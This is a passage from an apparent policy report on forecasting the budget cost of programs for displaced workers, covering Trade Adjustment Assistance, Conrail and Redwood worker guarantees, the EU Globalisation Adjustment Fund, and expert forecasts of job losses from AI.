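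Take-up is also likely to be high where someone else profits from each claim. In the 1970s the union often filed the petition, so workers only had to apply. Under Britain's Individual Learning Accounts, a training subsidy for adults that opened in 2000, the government paid training providers, who gained from every person they signed up. People opened far more accounts than the government had planned for, and it closed the scheme in 2001 after overspending and fraud. The health credit had no one recruiting claimants in this way.

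The American evidence also over-represents programs with low take-up, because benefits that nearly everyone claims attract fewer studies of why people don't claim them. The Senate Finance Committee asked for GAO's 2004 review of the health credit, and Congress ordered the 2010 review by law, at a time when legislators were concerned that few people were taking part.

Forecasters can do better than a historical average or an assumption of full take-up by estimating how many people drop out at each step the rules require. CBO did part of this in 2004, when it started from the share of displaced workers who exhaust their unemployment benefits. Even so, competent forecasters with similar information can produce very different estimates. When Congress passed the Trade Act of 2002, OMB (2002), the White House budget office, estimated that the law would cost $9.6 billion from 2002 to 2007, while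 CBO estimated $7.0 billion. OMB attributed about $1.0 billion of the gap to the expansion of TAA, for which the two offices had assumed different participation rates, spending speeds and growth in weekly benefits. It did not say how much of the $1.0 billion came from participation alone.

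## Cost per claimant and costs that fall on other programs

Forecasters must estimate the cost per claimant as well as the number of claimants. For Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the cost per claimant has depended mostly on weekly payments. The program spent $4.5 billion in its first 25 years, more than 97 percent of it on income support, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. An error in forecasting how many weeks workers would collect payments therefore mattered far more than an error in the price of a training course.

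### Benefit levels and duration

In the late 1970s the federal government ran several programs for displaced workers on very different terms. Gregory Ahart of GAO compared them for a House subcommittee in *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance* (1980), the source of the terms below.

| Program | Benefit | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unemployment insurance | Usually half of gross pay, up to a state maximum of $72 to $202 a week | 26 weeks, plus 13 when unemployment was high |
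| TAA | 70% of gross pay, up to the average manufacturing wage | 52 weeks, plus 26 for people in training or aged 60 and over |
| Redwood program for loggers | The income the worker would have had in the job | September 1984, or age 65 for those who had reached 60 by then |
| Rail program | Full average gross pay, up to $2,500 a month | Age 65 for those with five years' service |

All three special programs subtracted any unemployment insurance the worker received, so a week of benefits cost them more once that insurance ran out. For example, TAA guaranteed $210 a week to a worker who had earned $300. If the state paid the worker $150 a week in unemployment insurance for 26 weeks, TAA paid only the $60 difference during that time, or $1,560 in total. It then paid the full $210 a week, which added $5,460 by the end of the year. A worker who was unemployed for 52 weeks therefore cost TAA 4.5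 times as much as one who was unemployed for 26.

The average recipient in fiscal 1979 drew payments for about 28 weeks, close to the point where the weekly cost jumped, so a forecast based on the average duration can be misleading. If every worker in the example were unemployed for 28 weeks, TAA would pay each $1,980. If half were unemployed for 10 weeks and half for 46, the average duration would still be 28 weeks, but the average cost per worker would be $3,180, or 61 percent more.

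Under the stricter rules of 1981, the worker who was unemployed for a year would have received $150 a week from TAA for the second half of the year, or $3,900 instead of $7,020. The worker who found a job after 26 weeks would have received nothing from TAA.

Training also lengthens the period of support. The average worker who left the program in fiscal 2015 had spent 512 days, or about 73 weeks, in training. If state benefits covered the first 26 weeks and TAA paid the rest at about $326 a week, the average unemployment benefit that CBO expected for 2016, TAA income support would have cost roughly $15,000, more than the $13,062 cost of the training. A forecaster who expects a new program to offer longer courses has to raise the estimates for both training and income support.

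### Rail workers protected until 65

The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 combined several bankrupt northeastern railroads into a new company, Conrail, and set up a $250 million fund to protect the employees. GAO's *Proposed Amendments to Title V of the Regional Rail Reorganization Act* (1980) reports that Congress had been told the fund would be sufficient, because most of the money would go to one-time payments for people who left. The largest such payment was $20,000, so the fund could have bought out at least 12,500 workers.

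Monthly guarantees used up $181 million of the original $250 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Recommendations for Northeast Rail Service* (1981). The guarantee matched what a worker had earned in 1974, plus later wage increases. Earnings were unusually high that year because the failing railroads had hired few people. As a result, even employees working full time could collect a supplement. Between 8,000 and 10,000 active employees claimed one each month until Congress tightened the formula in 1980.

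By 1981 a surplus employee who stayed on the guarantee cost an average of $28,800 a year, including fringe benefits. After about eight months, the guarantee had cost more than the largest buyout, and few workers chose a buyout. Both options were known when the law was written, but the forecast assumed that most workers would take the lower-paying buyout.

Anyone with five years' service when the Rail Act took effect could keep the guarantee until age 65, so a 25-year-old could in principle draw payments for 40 years. GAO's *Employee Protection Provisions of the Rail Act Need Change* (1979) found that comparable federal plans stopped paying after six years. Conrail had declared 95 of its 103 marine employees surplus and could not transfer them to other kinds of work. It expected to pay them almost $23 million by 2010, or about $240,000 each.

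Estimates of the program's eventual cost, made after more than three years of payments, ranged from $884 million to $1.7 billion, between 3.5 and 7 times the original fund. GAO considered none of them reliable. The cost of a guarantee that lasts for decades depends on how many people resign, die or return to work, and on how the employer's business does. The planners had expected Conrail to carry 344 million tons of freight in 1980, but it carried 237 million. When Congress was drafting the 1980 changes, past data suggested that 250 to 350 surplus employees would be on furlough at any time. By early 1981 there were more than 1,700, which implies a cost of about $49 million a year.

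The $250 million limit applied only to the federal fund, and the law still required the railroads to pay if the money ran out. The fund was empty by February 1980, and Congress added $235 million later that year. By March 1981 the government had spent $319 million, and the Department of Transportation expected the total to reach $400 million by the end of the fiscal year, 60 percent above the original fund. In August 1981 Congress found that the protections had paid benefits "far in excess of levels anticipated" and called for a different system (U.S. Congress 1981). The estimates of $884 million and more were never tested, because they assumed that the existing guarantee would continue.

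Conrail also used the fund to shrink its train crews, which the fund's sponsors had probably not foreseen. Under a 1978 agreement with a union, it paid people to leave, at an estimated cost to the fund of $60 million. GAO accepted that the payments were legal but argued that Congress had meant to help people hurt by the reorganization, not by later staffing changes. The Department of Transportation defended the payments because they helped Conrail reduce its labor costs. The original estimate had made no allowance for an employer using the fund to pay for its own restructuring.

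### Loggers near Redwood National Park

When Congress added 48,000 acres to Redwood National Park in northern California in 1978, it similarly promised workers who lost timber jobs the wages and benefits they would have received had they kept those jobs. According to GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), no more than about 1,000 job losses were expected. Almost 6,000 people applied, and by the end of 1988 the program had spent $104 million on 3,500 of them, or about $29,700 each. The average TAA recipient had received about $1,600 by September 1979.

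The number of claims was high partly because the law "conclusively presumed" that the park had caused any layoff of a covered worker by an affected employer between May 1977 and September 1980. GAO's *Congress Should Scale Down Redwood Employee Program Benefits* (1980) estimated that 30 percent or more of the eligible workers had qualified during temporary stoppages for reasons such as bad weather or maintenance. If 30 percent of all 3,500 recipients had qualified this way, the remaining 2,450 or so would still be more than twice the number expected.

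The size of the benefit probably accounts for part of the rest. Union contracts normally protected the most senior workers from layoffs, but program officials told GAO that senior workers were using their seniority to be laid off first. One employer said that 46 of its 47 employees aged 55 or older had asked to be laid off. Union representatives generally denied that the benefits discouraged people from working, and GAO did not measure how many layoffs the benefits had caused. If the officials were right, the benefits raised the cost per claimant as well as the number of claimants, because senior workers earned more and qualified for larger payments. Severance for a worker with at least five years in the industry ranged from $32,000 to $45,000.

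The cost equation treats the benefit and the number of claimants as separate factors. A forecaster who doubles the benefit and leaves the other factors unchanged will forecast twice the cost, but the actual cost is likely to be higher. The Redwood case is extreme, since few programs replace all of a worker's pay. TAA's terms were milder, but employment officials in 32 of 38 states still told GAO that its payments gave people at least some reason not to return to work.

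### Gross and net cost

A program's gross cost is what it pays out, and its net cost also includes what it adds to or removes from other budgets. In the TAA example above, 13 weeks of extended unemployment benefits in a recession would have moved $1,950 of a year-long claim from TAA to unemployment insurance. TAA would have looked cheaper, but the worker would have received the same total.

Some of TAA's money replaced payments by private companies. Many workers in industries hurt by imports had union contracts that required employers to supplement their unemployment benefits, bringing the total to nearly 95 percent of take-home pay. These supplements did not reduce a worker's TAA payment. Workers in the metal industry could keep both payments and sometimes received more than they had earned at work. Auto workers had to repay part of the supplement to their employer, so some of the federal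 money reduced the car companies' costs.

The Trade Act of 1974 provided for a trust fund to pay for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), but the White House budget office refused to set it up. It argued that workers could train under the general federal training program, which mainly served disadvantaged people and set aside little for anyone else. In 1980 and 1981, more than 80 percent of TAA workers in training paid their own tuition and fees. TAA's low training spending in those years is therefore a poor guide to what a program would spend if it covered these costs.

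### Where Chinese imports hit hardest

The largest costs of displacement may fall outside the budgets of programs for displaced workers. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 that differed in how heavily they depended on industries facing new competition from China. Because changes in local demand could also increase a place's imports from China, the study used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rise as a producer.

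For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per resident. Medical benefits accounted for about $18 of this, although that estimate was imprecise. Social Security retirement benefits rose by about $10, disability insurance by more than $8, federal income assistance by about $7, and unemployment benefits by a little over $3. TAA, which Congress designed for workers displaced by trade, rose by 23 cents, less than half of one percent of the total.

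Disability insurance alone grew more than 30 times as much as TAA. Duration explains part of the difference, as it did for the rail workers. TAA payments stopped after a year or two, while people who start on disability insurance often stay on it until retirement age. The figures compare places with more and less exposure, so they do not give a national total. They also do not show that a better-funded TAA would have kept people off disability insurance.

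Displacement by AI could also move people out of the labor force. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four illustrative scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the most severe, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points and the share of people in the labor force falls by 4 points. People who have stopped looking for work cannot normally claim unemployment insurance, so a forecast based on unemployment alone would miss many affected people. Some would turn to disability insurance, early retirement or public health insurance.

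### Can a program pay for itself?

The government may recover some spending through taxes and lower benefit payments. The strongest evidence concerns wage insurance, which was open only to workers aged 50 and over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses Census Bureau earnings records to compare displaced workers just above and just below the age limit. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the benefit.

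Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first years after displacement, and they earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The study concluded that the benefit paid for itself even under conservative assumptions, because the government collected more tax and paid less in other benefits.

The result applies to a narrow group, and a larger program might not have the same effect. Some subsidized workers may have taken jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, and a comparison of workers around age 50 would not detect that. A program for all ages would also pay many younger people who would have found a job quickly without help. The saving depends on how many recipients change their behavior because of the supplement, relative to how many would have done the same without it.

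The evidence on TAA as a whole is less favorable. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012) summarizes a study that the research firm Mathematica and a partner did for the Labor Department. The researchers matched TAA participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance and followed both groups for about four years. Participants earned less, partly because many were in training instead of working. The study estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

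That figure measures the cost to society, so it cannot be compared with a budget score. Weekly payments cancel out because taxpayers lose what recipients gain. The loss comes mainly from the earnings participants gave up and the resources used for training. A score counts the weekly payments in full and ignores the lost earnings, except where they reduce tax revenue.

Critics of the evaluation question whether the two groups were alike. Matching accounts only for measured differences, and people who entered TAA may have had worse prospects in ways that records do not show. *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (Richardson 1982) offers some evidence of this. It compared people who received TAA in 1976 with similar people on ordinary unemployment insurance. The TAA group had more frequent and longer spells of unemployment, and age, industry, experience and the generosity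 of the benefits did not readily explain the gap. The evaluation also covered only four years, which is a short time to recover the cost of a long course, and the later part of that period fell in the recession that began at the end of 2007.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the matching problem by using the fact that some investigators approved more TAA petitions than others and that groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random. Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The evidence suggested that lasting gains came more from training than from income support.

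Hyman's design is more convincing on whether TAA helped workers, but its estimate applies to workers with borderline petitions, which one investigator would approve and another would refuse. Those workers may gain more or less than people with clear-cut cases. The $50,000 is also a gain in workers' earnings, not in government revenue. If a fifth of it came back in federal taxes, the Treasury would recover about $10,000, which is less than the average cost of training in 2015, even without counting income support. TAA could therefore benefit workers and still cost the government money.

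### What a score includes

A CBO score counts a program's own payments and the savings in other federal programs that follow directly from the bill. A score of TAA can therefore include lower spending on one benefit when people move to another.

By long-standing convention, scores usually leave out effects on the size of the economy, including changes in total employment, though CBO sometimes analyzes those effects separately for major bills. Most of the additional tax revenue in the wage insurance study came from people who would not otherwise have worked, so a conventional score would normally omit that revenue. If the study's result held for the whole program, the true net cost was zero or less, but CBO's 2015 score of about $0.4 billion could still have been an accurate forecast of payments.

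There are practical reasons for the convention of leaving a bill's economic benefits out of its cost estimate. Sponsors of almost any bill can argue that it will help the economy, but the evidence is rarely as good as it is for wage insurance. Counting these claimed benefits would give estimators more room for error and make bills harder to compare. However, the convention makes a program that gets people back to work faster look more expensive to legislators than it is.

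Scores also generally exclude interest on the money the government borrows to pay for a bill. They do not include state and local costs either, though CBO reports separately on requirements a bill imposes on states. Gains or losses in workers' earnings count only through their effect on federal taxes and benefits.

A score of a TAA bill would normally leave out the growth in disability and medical spending that Autor, Dorn and Hanson found. That spending would happen whether or not Congress passed the bill, so it belongs in the baseline. The score would include only the changes in that spending that the bill caused, for example by keeping some workers in a job long enough that they never applied for disability insurance.

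## Capped funds and unspent money

In an uncapped program, an error in the number of claimants or the cost of each one shows up in the budget. In a capped program the budget shows only part of the error:

spending = the cost of serving everyone who qualifies and claims, or the cap, whichever is lower

Suppose a program has a cap of $100 million and is forecast to spend $80 million. If demand is $60 million, $40 million of the cap goes unspent. If demand is $130 million, the program turns away or delays people whose help would have cost $30 million, but its accounts show spending only $20 million over the forecast.

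A cap also makes average demand a poor guide to spending. If a program is capped at $100 million and demand is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, average demand equals the cap. But the program spends either $50 million or $100 million, an average of $75 million, and leaves an average of $25 million of demand unmet. A forecaster who compared average demand with the cap would wrongly expect the program to spend all its money and turn nobody away.

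### How the European fund works

The EU created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF) in 2006 to show solidarity with people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. After a mass layoff, a national government can apply for a grant that now covers at least 60 percent of the cost of services such as job search help, training and support for starting a business. The European Commission assesses the application, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must approve each grant. Allowances can be at most 35 percent of the package, and the fund does not pay pensions or the severance that employers owe by law.

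The fund can draw on extra money outside the EU's regular spending limits, up to an annual ceiling, but it has no annual budget it is expected to spend. Any unused amount under the ceiling is therefore not idle cash, although the EU can lower the ceiling to make room for other spending. The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021), which covers the fund's earlier rules, and its *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025).

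| Period | Annual ceiling | Minimum layoffs | Causes covered | Applications | Amount requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | €500 million | 1,000, then 500 from 2009 | Trade; the financial crisis from 2009 to 2011 | 112 | €478 million |
| 2014–2020 | €150 million (2011 prices) | 500 | Trade or a global financial and economic crisis | 53 | €169 million |
| 2021–2024 | €186 million, then €30 million from 2024 (2018 prices) | 200 | Any large restructuring | 18 | €60 million |

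The application counts exclude applications that governments withdrew or the EU rejected. Governments requested about 14 percent of the combined ceilings in the first period, 16 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. These shares are approximate because the ceilings and requests are on different price bases.

The 2021 rules cover layoffs from any large restructuring, including those caused by digitisation or automation, and governments no longer have to prove the cause. The fund then received about five applications a year, compared with almost eight a year from 2014 to 2020, although a forecaster would have expected these changes and the lower threshold to bring in more.

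The wider rules probably still mattered. Five of the 18 applications involved fewer than 500 dismissals, and eight were based on reasons the old rules might not have accepted, such as a company's own financial crisis or a takeover. The Commission attributes none of the 18 to automation, though it lists one as "other". Automation may still have contributed to some of the layoffs, since governments now need to describe what happened only briefly.

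### Why governments rarely applied

From 2021 to 2024 the EU approved 17 grants worth a total of €52.2 million. The fund's ceilings for those years add up to €588 million, so the EU granted less than 9 percent of what the rules allowed. Only seven of the 27 member countries applied: Belgium, Spain, France, Italy, Germany, Greece and Denmark.

Low unemployment was one reason. The European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025) also credits short-time work schemes, which subsidized employers to keep staff on reduced hours during the pandemic. Restructurings with at least 500 job losses fell from 173 in 2020 to 41 in 2022.

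The fund's procedures also discouraged governments from applying. Payment came an average of 5.5 months after application, down from 7.2 months in the previous period, but 16 of the countries that did not apply still considered the process too long or complex. Some governments preferred to use other EU money they already had, such as the European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main fund for employment and training. Others objected to paying for services in advance or to the share of the costs they had to cover.

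Layoffs also often take longer than the fund's time limits allow. A government normally has to show 200 job losses within four or six months. Over the past ten years, the average restructuring with 100 to 999 job losses lasted 387 days, according to a European database of layoff announcements. A company that cuts 300 jobs in three equal waves, six months apart, could miss the threshold each time.

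Take-up of the fund has two stages, because a government has to apply before any worker can take part. A forecast that assumed every eligible layoff would lead to an application would be far too high, even if it accurately estimated how many workers would join. The first stage also affects the second, because some governments wait for approval before they start services. In surveys of seven finished cases, 36 percent of respondents said their help began more than a year after they lost their jobs. By then, some other laid-off workers had probably found work and no longer needed help.

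### Why the grants went partly unspent

Governments also spend much less than the EU grants them. The fund's absorption rate, the share of granted money that is spent, was 55 percent for 73 cases from 2007 to 2013 and 59 percent for 46 cases from 2014 to 2020. The Commission reports 63 percent for the seven finished cases from the current period and describes the change as progress.

The Commission compares spending of €9.1 million with €14.5 million granted. The three governments involved (Spain, Italy and France) had expected to help 2,534 workers and helped 1,904. These figures split the absorption rate into two factors:

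75 percent of expected participants × 84 percent of the planned cost per person = 63 percent

The €14.5 million seems to be a mistake, however. The European Commission lists the amount requested in each case, and the seven add up to €16.5 million. The total is €14.5 million only without Selecta, a French vending machine company, although the figures for spending and workers include it. A cut in Selecta's grant does not explain the gap, because the €52.2 million the EU granted in all 17 approved cases equals the amounts requested. With Selecta included, the calculation is:

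75 percent of expected participants × 74 percent of the planned cost per person = 55 percent

By this count, the absorption rate was no higher than in the fund's first period. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and Airbus accounted for 41 percent of the spending. Without Airbus, the rate would be 42 percent.

The same calculation for each case shows that the shortfalls had different causes:

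| Case | Workers helped, of those expected | EU money per person, as a share of the plan | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car industry, Catalonia | 93 of 450 (21%) | 39% | 8% |
| Metalworking, Basque Country | 80 of 300 (27%) | 54% | 14% |
| Air Italy | 601 of 611 (98%) | 42% | 41% |
| Car industry, Aragon | 263 of 320 (82%) | 62% | 51% |
| Porto Canale, Italy | 190 of 190 (100%) | 68% | 68% |
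| Selecta, France | 378 of 366 (103%) | 81% | 84% |
| Airbus, France | 299 of 297 (101%) | 99% | 100% |
| All seven | 1,904 of 2,534 (75%) | 74% | 55% |

Two Spanish cases, in Catalonia and the Basque Country, account for 92 percent of the shortfall in participants. In the other five cases, 97 percent of the expected number took part. Participation can exceed 100 percent of the expected number because workers dismissed after the application can sometimes join. Nearly every case cost less per person than planned. At Air Italy, almost everyone expected took part, but the fund spent less than half the planned amount per person.

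The Commission notes that in six of the seven cases the fund helped more people per euro than planned, and concludes that most cases were more cost-efficient than budgeted. Some of the difference may be a real saving, since many workers chose short courses. But some governments paid for services with national money instead. In Catalonia, workers took courses that the public employment service already offered, so the fund paid for no training there. This reduced the cost to the EU budget, but not necessarily the total cost of the help.

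Delay was part of the problem in Catalonia, where the services started late and ran for only six months instead of the usual 24. France started helping the Airbus workers early with its own money, and the services ran for 40 months. Most of the support went to people starting a business, and the fund can contribute up to €22,000 for each of them. Earlier research on the fund and the 2025 evaluation both found no correlation between absorption and the share of workers who found new jobs. The absorption rate is therefore better evidence of how well governments budget than of how much they help workers.

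### Is the spending "not programmable"?

The Commission argues that the fund's activities are "by definition, not programmable". Mass layoffs are unexpected, and nobody can know in advance how many there will be in a year or who will lose their jobs. So the fund has no spending targets, and the Commission does not treat the absorption rate as a measure of performance. It also says the fund needs a comfortable margin for the worst years.

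This argument is stronger for the ceiling than for the grants. The number of applications ranged from none in 2019 to 29 in 2010, and nobody could have forecast each year's figure accurately. But a government that applies for a grant already knows about the layoffs and is uncertain only about how many workers will take part and what services they will need. The Commission acknowledges that these are also hard to estimate, but governments have overestimated their costs on average in all three periods. A forecaster who expected them to spend 55 to 60 percent of their grants would have been close in each period.

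Governments have a reason to set high budgets. They can move money between services during a case, but the total cannot exceed the approved grant, so a government that asks for too little has to pay for any extra services itself. The Commission cites "high safety margins" in the budgets as one cause of the low absorption rates.

The European Commission's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2026) describes Finland's planned budget for helping workers displaced from Valmet Automotive, a Finnish company that builds cars for other manufacturers. Finland expected 233 of the 260 eligible workers, or 90 percent, to take part. The planned services included job search training for all 233 at €968 each, vocational training for 16 people at €5,000 each and start-up grants for five people at €9,600 each. Finland estimated the total cost at €683,850 and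 asked the fund for 60 percent of it, or €410,310.

Finland set aside €230,000, about a third of the budget, for 23 wage subsidies of €10,000 each to employers who hire the displaced workers. If only half that number found subsidised jobs, the total cost would fall by about 17 percent, even if everyone else took part as planned. Spending could also fall because Valmet was trying to win work from the defence industry and might rehire many of its former employees. If Finland spent 55 percent of the grant, the average for the seven finished cases, the fund would pay about €226,000.

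### A lower ceiling and wider eligibility

In February 2024 the EU lowered the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, because few governments were using it and the EU needed money for Ukraine and other priorities. The new ceiling looked sufficient based on recent applications. The largest annual total since 2021 was €21 million, in 2022, including €17.7 million for Air France.

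In 2010 the fund used €132.1 million, more than four times the new ceiling of €30 million. Multiplying the number of applications in each earlier year by the average request for its period gives a rough estimate that demand would have exceeded €30 million in nine of the fund's first 18 years, by the widest margin from 2009 to 2011. The requirements were stricter in most of those years than they are now. A ceiling based only on the years after 2020 would reflect a period of unusually few layoffs.

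The number of restructurings with at least 200 job losses rose from 205 in 2023 to 309 in 2024, the year the EU lowered the ceiling. The European Commission warned that the downturn could bring more applications after a delay.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) widened eligibility again, to people who still have a job but whose employer has told their representatives that it plans mass redundancies. The employer must normally expect to dismiss at least 200 people. It can include workers at its direct suppliers and at companies that process or finish its products, if their layoffs result from its own. The fund can pay for retraining, guidance and mentoring, but not for allowances, start-up grants or reduced working hours.

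For these workers, the decision to apply moves from the government to the employer. If an employer makes a valid request, its government must submit an application. This removes one of the main reasons for the low number of applications. But the employer has to pay the share of the cost that a government normally covers, and according to the regulation, such companies are often in financial difficulty. The fund's past use gives little indication of how many employers will agree to pay.

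The regulation's preamble raises the concern that the budget "could be insufficient", and its rules ration the money. At least 40 percent of the annual ceiling is reserved for people who have lost their jobs, although the EU can release whatever remains of that share after June 30. No company can receive more than €4 million a year in one country for workers at risk of losing their jobs. If the money runs out, the Commission can postpone an application to the following year.

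The European Parliament's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026) approved €210,000 for the fund's technical assistance, which it put at about 0.60 percent of the year's maximum. This implies a ceiling of roughly €35 million in current prices. Under that ceiling, about €21 million would be available for workers at risk before July, and five companies receiving the maximum per company would use nearly all of it. In a separate decision, the Parliament granted €7.5 million, about a fifth of the ceiling, for workers at Audi Brussels and its suppliers.

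The ceiling would also cover few workers. *European Commission proposing to mobilise almost €4 million to support workers* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports two proposed grants, €1.9 million for 416 workers at Casa, a bankrupt Belgian home furnishings chain, and €1.8 million for 420 at KTM, an Austrian motorcycle maker. At that average of about €4,400 per worker, €35 million would help some 8,000 workers a year. In 2024, companies announced almost 40,000 job losses in EU car manufacturing alone. Many of those workers would not have needed the fund, but a surge in applications from that one industry could exhaust it.

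### A training fund that ran short

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has uncapped income support and capped training money, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of spending within one program. GAO's 2000 review, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, covers a period when the number of certified workers rose by almost half in a year. Department of Labor officials told GAO that they had not expected the increase and did not know its cause. The figures combine TAA with the separate program for workers hurt by trade with Canada and Mexico.

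| | Fiscal 1998 | Fiscal 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers certified | 153,804 | 227,650 | +48% |
| People receiving basic income support | 26,241 | 36,910 | +41% |
| Basic income support, $ millions | 119.2 | 159.1 | +33% |
| People in training | 25,235 | 32,120 | +27% |
| Training costs, $ millions | 79.9 | 97.3 | +22% |

Income support grew almost as fast as the number of certified workers, while training money grew about half as fast, falling from $520 to $427 per certified worker. Some of the gap may reflect a strong job market, in which fewer people wanted a long course. Delays in enrolling newly certified workers are a less likely explanation, because workers could enter training before their state unemployment benefits ran out but could get income support only afterward.

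Rationing was also part of the reason, since some states had waiting lists or had suspended training. The Department of Labor divided the training money among the states, so one state could have run out and stopped enrolling people while others still had money. States could also hold grants for years, as TAA's accounts for fiscal 2016 showed. GAO's review and those accounts cover different years, so they do not show that shortages and unspent grants occurred at the same time. Even if they did, a national total would not show it, because it adds the states together.

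In 1987, the training money was nearly gone after three months. Forecasters could have predicted the year's total spending from the appropriation, but not how many people the program would turn away.

Estimating the demand that a cap leaves unmet requires a forecast of what the program would cost without the cap. CBO came close to this in 2004, when it estimated that doubling the training cap would cost an extra $1.2 billion over ten years. It expected about half of that to go to people who already qualified, which implies that the existing cap left about $60 million a year of demand unmet, or more than a quarter of the cap.

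## Deep uncertainty about job losses from AI

The number of claimants would be the hardest thing to forecast for an uncapped program serving workers displaced by AI, because experts disagree widely about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

Economists call it risk when people know the probability of each outcome, as with dice or a lottery. Under ordinary uncertainty, nobody knows the probabilities, but forecasters can estimate them from similar past cases, as CBO did when it used past railway spills to estimate the cost of future ones. Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that produces them. The boundary between ordinary and deep uncertainty is not sharp, because past cases never match the next one exactly.

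One cost forecast can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Forecasters can estimate the average weekly benefit from wages and the benefit rules. Most of the variation in take-up of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) came from changes in the rules, which forecasters can read. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating how many people will lose their jobs to AI in 2033.

### An argument against single scores

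This difference supports an argument against scoring an AI program with one number:

1. A score needs a probability distribution, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.
2. Nobody can defend such a distribution for job losses from AI.
3. A single score for an AI program therefore misleads legislators, because it looks as well founded as any other score.

The first premise is roughly true of uncapped programs. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and an estimator can't find the middle without judging how likely outcomes are to fall on each side of it. The premise is much weaker for a program with a tight cap. If a training fund can spend $450 million a year and demand would exceed that in every plausible case, the score will be close to $450 million a year regardless of how likely each case is.

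The score also covers only about ten years, so it does not depend on what AI does to jobs in 2050. Estimators can publish a score without a distribution, as CBO did in 1979 when it used a single "very rough" figure for the cost of covering suppliers' workers. But readers have little reason to trust such a score.

The second premise depends on how far forecasters disagree and on whether current data can settle the disagreement.

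### What forecasters expect

Many published forecasts concern productivity, not jobs. They often use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. An analysis using the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. These forecasts use different measures, but the gap between the highest and the lowest is too large for that to explain.

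CBO's assumption is close to the low end. According to Dynan and colleagues, its February 2026 outlook assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in nonfarm businesses over the next decade. Fortune (2026) reported that this would make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. CBO's previous outlook did not highlight generative AI, according to Third Way, a think tank. Douglas Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015 and wrote the fiscal policy paper with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, told The Center Square, a news service, that a forecast he wrote now would include a bigger boost, but "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

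Layoffs cannot be predicted from a productivity forecast alone, because a company that can produce more with the same staff may lower its prices and expand, or keep output steady and cut jobs. CBO's baseline for unemployment benefits projects slightly fewer people starting claims in 2036 than in 2026, so it shows no wave of layoffs from AI or anything else.

Direct forecasts of unemployment vary even more. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, whose median forecast for 2030 was 5 percent. In a labor force of about 170 million, 5 percent is 8.5 million unemployed people, and 10 to 20 percent is 17 to 34 million.

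### A survey that does give odds

Karger and colleagues asked people for explicit probabilities. Their final expert sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, taking about eight hours on average.

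Each respondent estimated the probability of three levels of AI capability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They then forecast the economy overall and within each scenario. The table shows their median forecasts.

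| | Overall | Slow scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labor force participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Labor force participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |

The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In 2050, it is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, a gap equal to about 11 million of today's 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs, and they caution that a world of rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. Most of the effect comes from people leaving the labor force rather than becoming unemployed.

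The economists' individual answers vary a great deal, although they did produce a distribution, which looks like a counterexample to the second premise. A quarter of them put the probability of the rapid scenario at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges and found an 80 percent chance that the participation rate in 2030 will be between about 57 and 65 percent, a difference of some 22 million adults. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the range is about 45 to 65 percent.

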